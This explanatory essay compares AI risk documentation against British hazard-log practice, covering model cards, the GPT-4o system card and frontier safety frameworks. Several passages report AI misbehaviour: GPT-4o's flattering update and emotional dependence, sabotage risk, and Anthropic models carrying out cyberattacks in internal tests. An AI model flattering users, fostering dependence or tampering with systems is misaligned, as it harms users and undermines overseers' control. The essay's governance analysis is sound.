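# AI risk registers that name hazards without controls, owners or reasons for accepting them

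## What does a complete entry in a risk register contain?

A risk register is an up-to-date record of the risks that a system or an organisation creates and of what people are doing about each one. Hospitals, railways and armed forces keep them. Safety engineers keep a similar record, the hazard log, for a single system such as a ship or a missile. The nearest public equivalents in artificial intelligence are model cards (short documents describing a model's uses, performance and limits), company policies for managing severe risks, and government bodies' assessments of the AI systems they use. These documents list things that could go wrong, such as a chatbot inventing facts or a coding model helping a stranger break into a computer network. Some contain only the list, so a reader can't learn from them what anyone is doing about a danger, whose job that is, or why the danger that remains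 is tolerable.

### The basic terms

Most of the vocabulary comes from product safety. The usual source is ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), known to engineers as Guide 51, which two international standards bodies wrote for people who write safety standards. It defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and a risk as the probability of that harm combined with its severity. A hospital chatbot that tells patients with heart attack symptoms to wait is a hazard. The risk depends on how many patients ask it, how often it gives that answer, whether they can still avoid the harm, and how severe the harm is.

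A control is any measure that makes the harm less likely or less severe. AI researchers usually call it a "mitigation". Residual risk is the risk that remains after controls are in place. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) contrasts it with inherent risk, the level before any control. Residual risk is never zero. ISO/IEC assume that every product contains some hazard, and they define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, so a safe product can still carry some risk.

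Someone therefore has to accept the remaining risk, which means deciding that it is small enough. This decision needs a limit set beforehand (the acceptance criterion), a recorded reason for tolerating the risk instead of reducing it further (the acceptance rationale), and a person or body entitled to decide (the acceptance authority). ISO/IEC treat "acceptable" and "tolerable" as synonyms, but the Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Management* (2026), a British code of practice for munitions, distinguishes them. Under the code, people who tolerate a risk keep it under review and go on reducing it if they can. The British usage is more useful for a register because it treats acceptance as a decision that someone will have to look at again.

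There are also two kinds of owner. A control owner must put one control in place and keep it working, while a risk owner is accountable for how the organisation manages the whole risk.

### The British hazard log, step by step

ASEMS, the UK Ministry of Defence's online safety and environmental manual for teams that buy and support military equipment, gives unusually explicit instructions for keeping a risk register. Its *SMP11. Hazard Log* (2022) describes a live document that stays with a system from the first design work to disposal. Besides hazards, the log holds the controls, the risk evaluations and the justifications for accepting risk, so some engineers find its name misleading. Its main use is to let a safety committee, or an auditor years later, trace which decisions people made, when and why. The ministry reminds staff that the log could be used in legal proceedings.

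A group of experts first identifies the hazards by going through the system with checklists, accident histories and structured "what if" questions. For each hazard, they then write out the accident sequence, the chain of events that leads from the hazard to someone getting hurt. This step is easy to skip, but it is important because one hazard can lead to several different accidents, several hazards can lead to the same accident, and a control may block one route to an accident while leaving another open.

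The next step is evaluation, in which the team estimates how likely and how severe each sequence is. ASEMS's *SMP07. Risk and ALARP Evaluation* then requires the team to compare the estimates with tolerability criteria and judge whether the risks are acceptable as they stand. The Ministry of Defence tells munitions assessors to assume the worst case where information is missing.

The team then records the agreed control for each accident and gives every control an owner. Reports from the log must separate controls already in place from those only planned or being considered, because only the existing ones protect people who rely on the system today. The team also checks whether other hazards in the log share the same accident sequence.

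For each hazard, the log must contain either a recommendation for further action or a formal record that the risk was accepted, with the argument that it is ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"). Under this British test, risk reduction may stop only when further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. The suggested layout for an entry likewise calls for a description of the action taken or a justification for taking none, with no option to leave out both.

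Under ASEMS's *SMP09. Risk Acceptance* (2022), the people responsible can accept a risk only if they have done everything reasonably practicable to reduce it and it is now either broadly acceptable, or both tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). They must check this for each accident and for all accidents together, since many small risks can add up to a large one. A tight project budget does not justify accepting a risk. Later modifications to the system can invalidate an acceptance that was sound when signed.

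An entry stays open, and its ALARP argument stays provisional, until someone confirms with evidence that all the controls are satisfactorily complete. ASEMS gives the example of a control that depends on an operating procedure, which may not be written until long after the design stage. Nobody may delete a hazard. If it turns out to be irrelevant, the log's administrator closes it, marks it "out of scope" or "not considered credible", and records why. Equipment should not go into service until someone has formally declared its risks ALARP, though the ministry exceptionally allows that declaration, under strict guidelines, while some controls are still outstanding.

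Ordinary corporate registers put one name beside each risk, but the procedure's hazard log assigns owners to controls instead of hazards. A hazard usually has several kinds of controls, and different people have the power to carry them out. For example, the main contractor can change a design but cannot retrain the maintenance crews. The training authority can retrain them but cannot make the operators follow a new procedure. A single hazard owner would therefore be answerable for other people's work, whereas a control owner has a job that one person can finish and an auditor can check.

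A complete entry needs both owners for the individual parts of a risk and an owner for the whole, because otherwise each owner might do their own part while nobody watches the total. The British system keeps responsibility for the whole at a higher level. According to ASEMS (2024), the duty holder, a person with formal responsibility for the safety of an activity, ultimately owns the risk. Under the Ministry of Defence code for munitions, the accountable person stays accountable for risk management even when another organisation performs it.

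An entry is incomplete if it names a hazard but lacks a control, an owner or a reason for accepting the risk. A recorded decision to add no control fills the control field if it includes the reason and the name of the person who made it. Most entries are incomplete early in a project, and this doesn't start to matter until people begin to use the system.

Ziosi and colleagues also want the register as a whole to document the scope and assumptions of the team's search for risks, its methods, and the changes between versions. Without that, a reader cannot tell whether the team considered a missing hazard and dismissed it or never thought of it.

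### Lists that do a different job

Not every list of AI dangers should be held to this standard. The best-known catalogue, the AI Risk Repository at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), collects risks from published frameworks and sorts them by cause and domain. Its *Repository Update* (2025) announced a version with more than 1,700 coded risks. (The page lists the number of frameworks as 65, but its version history adds up to 74.) None of these risks is tied to a particular system in a particular place, so there is no owner to name and no residual risk to accept. A team can use this research database to check its own register for omissions but should not rely on it too heavily. Ziosi and colleagues repeat earlier researchers' warning that such taxonomies can give a misleading sense of completeness.

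MIT researchers also keep a separate database of controls. In *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025) extracted 831 mitigations from 13 documents by governments, standards bodies and researchers, and recorded an identifier, a name and a description for each. Seven of the documents explicitly link their mitigations to categories of risk, two do so only implicitly, and four, which supply just 71 of the mitigations, do not do so at all. Still, in an earlier version of the work, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025), the team complained that many mitigations did not specify which type of risk they were meant to address, and called for a map from risks to mitigations. An organisation that copied the 1,700 risks and the descriptions of the 831 mitigations into one spreadsheet would still have to work out which control belonged to which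 hazard.

In their work on the mitigation database, Saeri and colleagues found that documents use terms such as "red teaming" (attacking a system on purpose to find its faults) for different actions, done by different people, with different ideas of how those actions reduce risk. A reader therefore learns very little from "red teaming" in the control column until the entry specifies who attacks what and who repairs the faults they find. A control's inclusion in the database also doesn't show that it works. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026), which extends the MIT taxonomy with measures people took after real AI incidents, criticises the original for relying solely on published literature. The 2026 paper is also a catalogue, though one closer to practice.

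A bare list of hazards is also legitimate as a first pass. ASEMS's *Preliminary Hazard Identification and Analysis* (2022) tells project teams to write down the main hazards and accidents as early as they can, while the design is still easy to change. The team's report covers the information it used, its method, the people it consulted and the hazards it found, but need not include controls. Those hazards become the first entries in the hazard log, and the team then takes them through the rest of the procedure. The bare list becomes a problem when a team publishes it and never does that later work.

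A warning to users, such as the line under many chat windows saying that the model can make mistakes, is a control, and a register may list it as one. It informs users of a hazard so that they can protect themselves, but it does not describe what the developer has done, and it ranks last in the order of controls.

### Which controls to prefer

ISO/IEC rank controls in a fixed order of priority. The first is inherently safe design, which changes the product to remove or reduce the hazard. Guards and protective devices come next, for hazards that design cannot reasonably remove. Information for users, including warnings and instructions, comes last and must not replace the other two. The order reflects how each kind of control can fail. Safety built into the product is likely to keep working, but even well-made guards can break or people can get round them, and users may not follow what they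 read.

The ranking of controls applies imperfectly to AI. Ziosi and colleagues treat removing dangerous material from training data as the closest thing to safe design, since a model that never learned how to make a pathogen needs no safeguard to stop it from explaining how. The evidence they collect is mixed. Filtering may reliably prevent a model from gaining knowledge of complex scientific and engineering subjects, but it seems to work poorly against simpler tendencies such as toxic language. "Unlearning" methods, which try to remove knowledge after training, suppress it in most situations, but determined attackers can bring it back. Many AI controls are also too new to have a track record. A developer therefore cannot infer a control's strength from its rank, so the entry needs evidence that the control works on the system in question.

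### A worked example

Suppose a hospital runs a chatbot that reads patients' descriptions of their symptoms and advises them to come in, book an appointment or wait. The hospital and all the figures are invented. Each year 200 patients write to the chatbot during a true emergency. It misses 5% of these emergencies, so it tells 10 people a year to wait when they need an ambulance. The table shows two entries for this hazard. A real register would also name the person in each role.

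| Field | Incomplete entry | Complete entry |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The chatbot may give inaccurate advice about urgent symptoms | The chatbot tells a patient having an emergency, such as a heart attack, to wait |
| Accident sequence | Blank | Patient describes chest pain in unusual words; chatbot rates it as not urgent; patient stays at home; treatment starts hours late |
| Evaluation | "High" | 200 emergencies × 5% = 10 missed a year; possible death |
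| Control | Blank | Escalation rule: a message containing any listed danger sign goes straight to a nurse, whatever the chatbot's rating |
| Control owners | Blank | Software lead (the rule); head nurse (staff to answer the messages) |
| Evidence | Blank | In trials the rule caught 320 of 400 emergencies that the chatbot had missed, or 80% |
| Residual risk | Blank | 10 × 20% = 2 missed a year |
| Risk owner | Blank | Head of the emergency department |
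| Acceptance criterion | Blank | Fewer misses than the nurses' telephone line, which misses 4 in 200 |
| Acceptance rationale | Blank | Meets the criterion; the hospital considered two further controls and rejected them for recorded reasons |
| Acceptance authority | Blank | Medical director, signed 1 December 2026 |
| Review date | Blank | 1 June 2027, or at once if the model or the rule changes |

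The incomplete entry is true, but a patient could learn nothing useful from it. A critic can challenge the complete entry, starting with the recorded reasons for rejecting other controls. The first rejected control was a design change that would have stopped the chatbot advising on symptoms. Patients would then have gone back to the telephone line, where nurses miss 4 emergencies in 200, compared with the chatbot's 2. The second was to have a nurse read every conversation. The hospital estimated that this would catch about one more emergency a year but take several nurses away from the emergency department, where their absence would probably do more harm. Someone may dispute that estimate, but it is a better reason than "We could not afford it", which the British defence rules would not permit.

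The residual risk depends on the 80%, which has to be the share of the chatbot's misses that the rule catches. If the hospital had instead tested the rule on emergencies in general, it might have found that the rule caught 160 of the 200, which is also 80%. But the 40 that the rule missed could include all 10 that the chatbot misses, since a patient who describes chest pain oddly may well confuse both. The residual risk would then still be 10 a year. The size of the trial matters too. If the rule had caught 8 out of 10 misses instead of 320 out of 400, the result would also be 80%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 49% to 94%. At the bottom of that range, about 5 emergencies a year would get through, and the chatbot would fail the hospital's criterion.

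The control also creates a hazard, because a rule that reacts to every mention of chest pain will send the nurses many patients with indigestion, and a long queue may delay the one having a heart attack. ISO/IEC caution against reducing one risk in a way that creates an intolerable new one, so the queue needs its own entry, with its own control and owner. If the head nurse finds in March that urgent messages are waiting forty minutes, the medical director's approval no longer applies to the system patients are using, and the original entry must be reopened before its June review.

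## Do model cards say what is being done about the risks they name?

A hospital that wanted a symptom chatbot would probably build it on a model someone else had trained, and its engineers would check that model's card for dangers. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, then at Google, proposed these cards in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018). They wanted developers to describe every model in the same format, covering ethics and fairness as well as accuracy, so that people could compare models before choosing one. They wrote mostly for AI practitioners and software developers, but they also hoped that people harmed by a model could use its card to seek a remedy.

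The original model card template covered much of what belongs in a risk register entry. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) describes nine sections, which included the parties responsible for the model, how to contact them, the risks they foresaw and how they had mitigated them. No section covered the remaining risk or the reason for accepting it, so even a fully completed card would be an incomplete entry by the standard of a British hazard log.

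Most model cards are now on Hugging Face, a website where anyone can publish a model, and their risk sections are optional. Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible AI in the OSS*, found that individuals had contributed about 88% of the site's 456,545 ready-to-use models. So a card is typically the work of one person without a safety team, and its readers are typically other developers.

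### Most risk sections are blank forms

Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) collected about 461,000 Hugging Face model cards in July 2024 for *RiskRAG*. An automated search found sections on risks, limitations, bias, misuse and similar subjects in 64,116 of them, or 14%. In 96% of those cards, the risk section was an exact duplicate of another card's, which left 2,672 distinct texts.

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025), a second paper on the same cards, reported that 52,983 of the 64,116 risk sections were the default template with nothing filled in. Others only pointed to a different card. That leaves 9,668 cards with any real content about risk, or 2.1% of the total. The 14% figure therefore greatly overstates how many cards discuss risk, and the 96% figure mostly counts blank templates rather than warnings that developers copied from each other.

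Chakraborti and colleagues separately reached almost the same result. They collected their data in June 2024, removed placeholder text such as "More information needed", and found risk documentation for 2.2% of the ready-to-use models.

Some developers copy real text, which isn't always careless, because many models on the site are modified versions of a well-known one and probably share its faults. But a copied section can't cover whatever the modification changed.

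*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) found limitations sections in 17.4% of 32,111 model cards from October 2022. Rao and colleagues re-examined that collection and counted 4,179 cards with real risk content, about 13%. (They give two different totals for its risk sections, so the true share could be nearer 16%.) The share later fell from 13% to 2%, even though the number of cards with real risk content more than doubled. The share probably fell partly because software tools now generate cards automatically, including the blank template, so the total has grown much faster than the number of cards written by people.

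The most popular models seem to do much better. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most downloaded open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) in January 2026 and reported safety-specific fields for 75% of them. This doesn't show that documentation improved from 2% to 75% in eighteen months, because the 500 are a tiny and unusual group and the analysis relied on keywords. A card could count as covering a category of risk if it used one relevant term. Chae and colleagues also complain that safety sections often consist of general disclaimers and leave out the tests the developer ran and the conditions under which the safeguards fail. Among the 500, the number of downloads had essentially no relationship to how much a card contained about safety and governance.

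Chakraborti and colleagues studied a smaller set of fully open models in more detail (7,902 according to their abstract, 7,092 according to their tables). Developers who reported any evaluation of their model had about two and a half times the odds of documenting its risks as developers who reported none. But among 789 models on a public leaderboard, more accurate models were less likely to have a risk section, with 53% lower odds for each standard deviation of extra accuracy. Models trained on medical data were no more likely to have one than the rest.

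### Which dangers developers write about

To see which hazards developers notice, Rao and colleagues used a language model to extract 37,401 mentions of risk from the cards, then merged the repeats into a catalogue of 2,863 distinct risks. They checked samples by hand and agreed with the software's output 90% of the time on what counted as a risk and 84% of the time on its category. They then compared the developers' mentions with 967 risks from an earlier version of MIT's AI Risk Repository and 869 real cases from the AI Incident Database, which collects news reports of harm.

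Developers wrote mostly about bias and toxic output (44% of mentions) and about technical failures (37%). These are real problems, and together they account for about half of the recorded incidents. The gaps are elsewhere:

| Category of risk | Share of developers' mentions | Share of researchers' list | Share of recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use, such as fraud | 4% | 17% | 22% |
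| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

The last column calls for some caution, because a deepfake scam makes the news when it is exposed, while a slow loss of jobs or human judgement may never be recorded as an "incident". The researchers' attention to slow harms may therefore be foresight rather than error. The cards' shortage of entries on malicious use is harder to excuse, since fraud is common and well reported.

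Many entries in the catalogue are also too vague to act on, such as "makes mistakes" and "generates confusion". One developer of a text-to-video model listed the risk that it "outputs realistic faces", which could refer to many different harms. Anyone choosing a control for that entry would first have to work out who would use the faces, and for what.

### What developers asked for

In the *RiskRAG* study, Rao and colleagues also studied what a better card would contain. They reviewed eight papers and then held 40-minute sessions with 16 AI developers. Each developer used a draft card to decide whether to use a popular language model in a chatbot that would help filter job applicants. The researchers revised the card over five rounds, until no important new complaints came up. The developers wanted risks specific to the model, a clear structure, an order of priority, links to real uses, and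 practical ways of reducing each risk. One objected that the original card offered no alternative for a task the model didn't suit.

So developers want controls, but the final list of requirements doesn't include owners or reasons for accepting the remaining risk, perhaps because the participants were judging the card as customers. A customer wants to know what to do about a fault, and may not care much who at the supplier is responsible for it until something goes wrong.

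The tool from this work, also called RiskRAG, drafts a risk report from a model's description. It finds similar models' cards and similar cases in the incident database, and a language model rewrites their risks and mitigations in a standard form. It also generates four likely uses of the model and matches the risks to them. The researchers tested it on popular models whose cards already had good risk sections. The version used for the reports recovered 75% of the risks that the developers had listed, but only 20% of the risks it produced matched anything in those cards. The researchers checked ten of the reports by hand and judged most of the extra risks to be relevant ones that the developers had left out.

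They then ran two user tests. In one, 50 developers read an ordinary card for one model and a RiskRAG report for another, and wrote an email asking a manager to approve a model for use in hiring. The developers rated the RiskRAG report higher for offering clear ways to reduce risks (4.08 versus 3.08 on a five-point scale), and 74% preferred the report overall. The differences in ease of understanding and relevance to the task were not statistically significant. The sample was narrow, since all 50 were men under 40 living in the United States.

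The other test was better designed. In it, 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals chose between two comparable models for a media company and explained their choice. They then read either the ordinary risk sections or a RiskRAG report, and reconsidered. With RiskRAG, developers and designers identified more risks and gave better explanations, and developers also proposed more mitigations. The media professionals' improvement was not statistically significant. Developers and media professionals also became less confident after reading. Rao and colleagues present this as a sign of more careful thought and say that confidence fell further with RiskRAG, but the difference from the ordinary risk sections was not statistically significant.

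These results are encouraging about format, and the comparison was fair because the researchers chose ordinary cards with unusually full risk sections. But the mitigations in a RiskRAG report come from other models' cards. "Filter the outputs" is a suggestion, with no evidence in the report that anyone has built a filter or that it works. The tests measured how well people reasoned, not whether anyone later put a control in place.

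### Who looked for controls, and what they found

We can't tell from most of this research whether developers are doing anything about the risks they name. Liang, Chakraborti and both teams led by Rao counted or classified text about risk. Chae's team also counted acceptable use policies, which are a kind of control because they prohibit certain uses, and found them for 21% of the 500 models. These policies are often weak, because many models come with standard open-source licences that let people use them for anything, and a maker who has released a model for download usually has no practical way to detect violations.

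Two studies looked at controls directly. *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models* (2024) sorted the mitigations in developers' documents by who was supposed to carry them out and when. Nearly two thirds (108) were suggestions for the people who would later use the model, compared with 48 measures that developers took while building it and 13 that they took afterwards. The most common suggestion, at about 30%, was to carry out a risk assessment for the intended use. Many of the suggestions were too general to act on.

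*Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) checked ten model cards against 43 ethical requirements drawn from guidelines and documentation frameworks. Earlier studies had praised five of the cards, and the other five belonged to models then popular on Hugging Face. Only a few cards described any safety measures, such as tests for harmful output. One gave direct contact details for its developers, and none explained how someone could contest harmful behaviour or obtain redress for it. None explained trade-offs, such as between accuracy and fairness, which was the requirement closest to a reason for accepting a risk. Ten cards are too few to estimate a percentage for the whole site, but the average card is unlikely to be better, since half of these had been praised.

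### Are controls the deployer's job?

Developers can reasonably argue that they can't foresee every use of a general-purpose model, since the same model may summarise football reports for one customer and triage patients for another. On this view, the deployer, the organisation that puts the model to use, is responsible for the controls, and the developer only needs to warn of the risks in the model card.

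The hospital has to supply some parts of an entry. Only the hospital knows how many of its patients write in during an emergency, only the hospital can assign nurses to the urgent messages, and the maker has no authority to accept a risk to the hospital's patients. *Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) therefore presents a short public card for one particular use of an AI system instead of for a model. The card lists risks next to their mitigations and includes a channel for reporting problems. In a test with 235 people, participants worked faster and wrote better emails about a proposed system with the card than with a full report, so keeping a card short does not justify leaving controls out.

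The defence fails for hazards that come from the model itself. A deployer usually can't see what was in the training data, and Chae and colleagues note that many models are also trained on the output of other models without any mention of it in their cards. The hospital's engineers then can't tell where a model's refusal patterns or biases came from. Only the maker can remove dangerous material before training. If the card contains only a warning, the deployer is left with the weakest kind of control.

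Likely uses are more predictable than the defence implies. RiskRAG generates four plausible uses from a model's description, and developers can presumably do at least as well for a model they built. This evidence is limited because nobody checked the predictions against how people later used the models. Still, a developer who expects medical use could publish the model's error rate on medical questions and specify which checks a hospital must add. This would give the hospital information it needs to take responsibility for the risks, which an instruction to "carry out your own risk assessment" does not provide.

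### Emotional reliance on GPT-4o

The defence is weakest when the same company makes and deploys the model. OpenAI, for example, trains its models and runs ChatGPT, the product through which most people use them. Like other leading developers, it publishes system cards, which are much longer than ordinary model cards and cover safety tests and safeguards.

Parts of OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (August 2024) come close to a hazard log. One hazard was that the model's voice mode might imitate somebody's voice without permission. OpenAI restricted the model to a few preset voices, added a detector that ends the conversation if the voice departs from the preset, reported the detector's test results, and judged the residual risk to be minimal. The entry has a control, evidence and a brief reason for accepting the remaining risk, but no named owner.

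The GPT-4o card treated emotional reliance differently. During early testing, OpenAI had noticed people talking to the model as if they had formed a bond with it. The card warned that users might come to need less human contact, which could comfort lonely people but might also damage healthy relationships. OpenAI promised further study, but the card gave no control, owner, limit or reason for accepting the risk in the meantime. That would be a normal first entry for a newly noticed hazard if the public had not already been using GPT-4o since May.

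OpenAI did carry out the study, and published it with the MIT Media Lab in March 2025. In the four-week trial of about 1,000 people, those who used ChatGPT most also reported more loneliness and more emotional dependence on it. Participants chose how long to use it, so lonely people may have used it more. The following month OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and withdrew it within days. In its published account of the mistake, the company acknowledged that such behaviour could encourage emotional over-reliance, and that it had not tested specifically for flattery before release.

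In October 2025, fourteen months after the card, OpenAI announced a more definite control when it said it would add emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for future models. It also estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With some 800 million weekly users at the time, that is more than a million people. Such a test becomes an acceptance criterion only if a bad enough score stops a release. In February 2026 OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, saying that few people still chose it.

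In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI in California, alleging that it designed GPT-4o to foster psychological dependence and that the chatbot helped their son plan his death. Seven more suits followed that November, several from bereaved families, alleging that OpenAI had released the model too early despite internal warnings. OpenAI denies responsibility for the boy's death and has argued in court that he misused the product. The system card shows that OpenAI had identified emotional reliance as a possible danger a year before the first of these suits, but not that reliance caused any of the deaths or that a control in 2024 would have prevented them.

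## Do AI policies and assessments link each risk to a control, an owner and a limit?

A system card describes one model at the time of its release. The leading developers also publish frontier safety frameworks, which are standing policies for managing severe risks from their most capable models, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. Companies promised these policies at a summit in Seoul in 2024. A company can use its framework to settle the controls, owners and limits before it has built a dangerous model that it wants to sell.

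In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI checked how far companies do this. They scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the highest score on each criterion would score 54% overall.

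These percentages measure how fully a framework covers the criteria, so a score of 34% does not mean a company has dealt with a third of its risks. A criterion earns 0% if the framework never mentions it and 50% if the framework covers it in moderate detail but with important gaps. Firm promises earn more than phrases such as "we may consider".

### How paired thresholds work

The study's standard relies on pairs of thresholds. A key risk indicator is a measurable sign of the danger, usually a model's score on a test of some dangerous skill. A key control indicator measures how well the safeguards work, such as the share of jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards) that succeed. The company sets a threshold for each in advance. If the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must reach its own, and if it can't, the company stops development or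 deployment until it can. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, recalls helping to develop this idea in 2023. The hope was that a company would hurry to build certain safeguards if its policy ruled out a more capable model until they existed.

To choose the two thresholds, a company needs a limit on the residual risk, which Stelling and colleagues call a risk tolerance. One of their examples is a chance of less than 1% a year of economic damage above $500 million. Suppose that a company adopts this limit for cyberattacks, and its analysts estimate that a model with a certain score on a hacking test would bring the yearly chance of such an attack to 20% if it had no safeguards. (The 20% is invented.) The safeguards must then stop at least 19 in 20 of these attacks:

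20% × (1 − 0.95) = 1%

The test score is the risk threshold, and the 95% reduction is the control threshold. Without the 1% limit, the company could not have calculated the 95%, and "strong safeguards" would have had no definite meaning. The company also needs a safety margin in case the analysts' estimate is wrong. If the true chance without safeguards is 40%, the same safeguards leave a residual risk of 2%, twice the limit.

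### What the twelve frameworks leave out

Stelling and colleagues published every company's score on every criterion. The table shows the median and best scores for the criteria closest to the parts of a complete register entry.

| Part of an entry | What the study looked for | Median | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance criterion | A tolerance in numbers, as probability times severity | 0% | 0% |
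| Acceptance criterion | A process for setting the tolerance | 0% | 5% (Google DeepMind) |
| Link from risk to control | Reasons why the paired thresholds keep risk below the tolerance | 17.5% | 50% (Google DeepMind) |
| Control | Precise safeguards against misuse for each threshold | 25% | 50% (four companies) |
| Evidence | Proof that those safeguards meet the thresholds | 17.5% | 25% (six companies) |
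| Risk owner | A defined owner for every key risk | 10% | 75% (Microsoft) |

Several frameworks include numbers, which makes the missing risk tolerances easy to overlook. OpenAI counted a harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or caused hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. For some kinds of misuse, xAI set the threshold at more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Both definitions set a level of harm, but no limit on how likely the company would let that harm become. Google DeepMind declined to set acceptance criteria for misalignment (a model pursuing goals that its makers did not intend), saying that its thresholds for that risk were still exploratory.

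Other industries do state probabilities. Ziosi and colleagues cite American aviation guidance, under which failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. AI developers have almost no records from which to estimate the worst outcomes, while those industries have decades of them. But a company that can't measure a risk well can still say how much it would tolerate, and the uncertainty is a reason for a wider safety margin.

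Most AI companies use capability thresholds instead, treating what a model can do as a stand-in for the harm it might cause. Ziosi and colleagues object that this leaves out other factors that affect the risk, such as how many people are trying to misuse the model and how well their targets can defend themselves. Two models with the same test score could carry very different risks if one is open to the public and the other only to a few vetted laboratories. Capability tests also reveal little about harms such as discrimination, for which a numerical limit may not make much sense.

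No company documented how it would set a risk tolerance. Almost all scored zero for consulting regulators or the public, and none justified departing from the norms of other industries. Google DeepMind scored 5% for mentioning that research and industry forums inform its thresholds.

No company showed in advance that its safeguards would meet its thresholds, and none set a usable numerical target such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks. Amazon did best on protecting the model itself from theft (50% for proof), because it verifies some of its security measures mathematically. Measures against loss of control, where people can no longer direct or shut down a model, had a median score of 6%. Stelling and colleagues left system cards out of the study, so test results like those for the voice detector in OpenAI's GPT-4o card earned no credit, although they are the kind of evidence that a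 register needs. A company can reasonably put the target in its framework and the result in the card. The missing targets are the more serious gap, since without them nobody can tell whether a published test result is good enough.

Only Microsoft explicitly designated risk owners, by delegating authority to senior executives. NVIDIA and Anthropic scored 50% for describing related roles. Anthropic had a Responsible Scaling Officer, but its policy didn't make clear whether this person owned the risks or advised the people who did. Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50% for their procedures for deciding whether to go ahead with a model. So a reader could often find out how a company would decide on a release, but rarely who looks after a particular risk between releases. The study has no separate criterion for control owners, so its standard is easier to meet in that respect than the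 British hazard log's.

NVIDIA described something close to a hazard log, a "comprehensive repository of potential hazards" that it maps to its assets. NVIDIA scored 16% overall, below the median, which suggests that one good component helps little if the rest of the framework is thin.

### Published promises and actual practice

The scores cover what companies promised in public, and practice can be better or worse. xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, although its framework promised to share test results. Anthropic, by contrast, has done more than its policy promised. In February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause on its own if its safeguards fell short. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company paused the general release of new advanced models that November so that safety and security measures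 could keep up. A score based on written commitments would have fallen after the first decision without reflecting the second.

Stelling and colleagues also scored only whether a process exists, so a company could set its danger threshold far too high and still get credit for having one. The boundary between "partially addressed" (25%) and "moderately addressed" (50%) is a matter of judgement, although the team published its reasons for all 780 scores so that others can challenge them.

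Other raters rank the companies differently. Meta scored 21% in this study and Google DeepMind 20%, while a separate scorecard, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Raters who favour Google DeepMind also count safety research and model cards, whereas SaferAI counted only commitments in the framework, and Google DeepMind's were full of optional phrasing. SaferAI's own position also calls for caution, because it helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third, and took its criteria from an earlier proposal that several of the same researchers had co-written. Neither fact affects the main finding here, because anyone can check the twelve documents for a tolerance that includes a probability.

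### What changed in 2026

A new version of a framework can have more gaps than the old one. In 2025 xAI changed "would" to "may" in several commitments. Google DeepMind replaced the names of three internal councils in its framework with "appropriate governance function", so readers could no longer tell which body was responsible. Neither company published a clear justification for its changes.

Anthropic and OpenAI, the two highest scorers, published new policies in 2026, after SaferAI finished scoring. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) went through five versions between February and July. It contains a table with columns for capability thresholds, Anthropic's own plans, and its recommendations for the whole industry.

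Some thresholds are unusually exact. Anthropic will consider its threshold for automated AI research met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It will also consider the threshold met if it observes or expects AI progress at twice the earlier rate, plausibly because of automation, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

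The matching controls are less exact. For chemical and biological weapons that already exist, Anthropic promises to keep or improve specific protections, including filters at least as robust as an earlier set. For models that might sabotage important work, its own plan is to publish reports describing their capabilities, its monitoring and the level of risk. Its recommendations for the industry are stricter and call for a strong argument that models will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects to meet that standard but won't guarantee it, and says it cannot commit to the recommendations unilaterally. Its reason is that the danger depends on every developer, and if the careful companies stopped while others continued, the least careful would determine how fast development proceeds.

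The policy also requires Risk Reports, which are closer to a register than the policy is. They describe the threats, the controls in place and the overall level of risk. They also explain why Anthropic thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks, which is the equivalent of a register's reasons for accepting a risk. The misalignment chapter in the August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight claims, each with its own argument, then lists limitations and gives an overall assessment.

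SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that the company also raised its rating for the risk that models might tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions, from "very low" to "low". It did so because of a series of security incidents, including cyberattacks that three Anthropic models had carried out during internal tests. Reassessing a risk after an incident is good practice, and few model cards show any sign of it. But a rating, like OpenAI's test for emotional reliance, sets no limit unless a bad enough result stops the model's use. The August report also lists changes to two thresholds since the previous edition, one for automated AI research and one for novel biological and chemical weapons. A company may have good reasons to move a threshold, but it then needs to check whether the risks it accepted under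 the old one are still acceptable under the new one.

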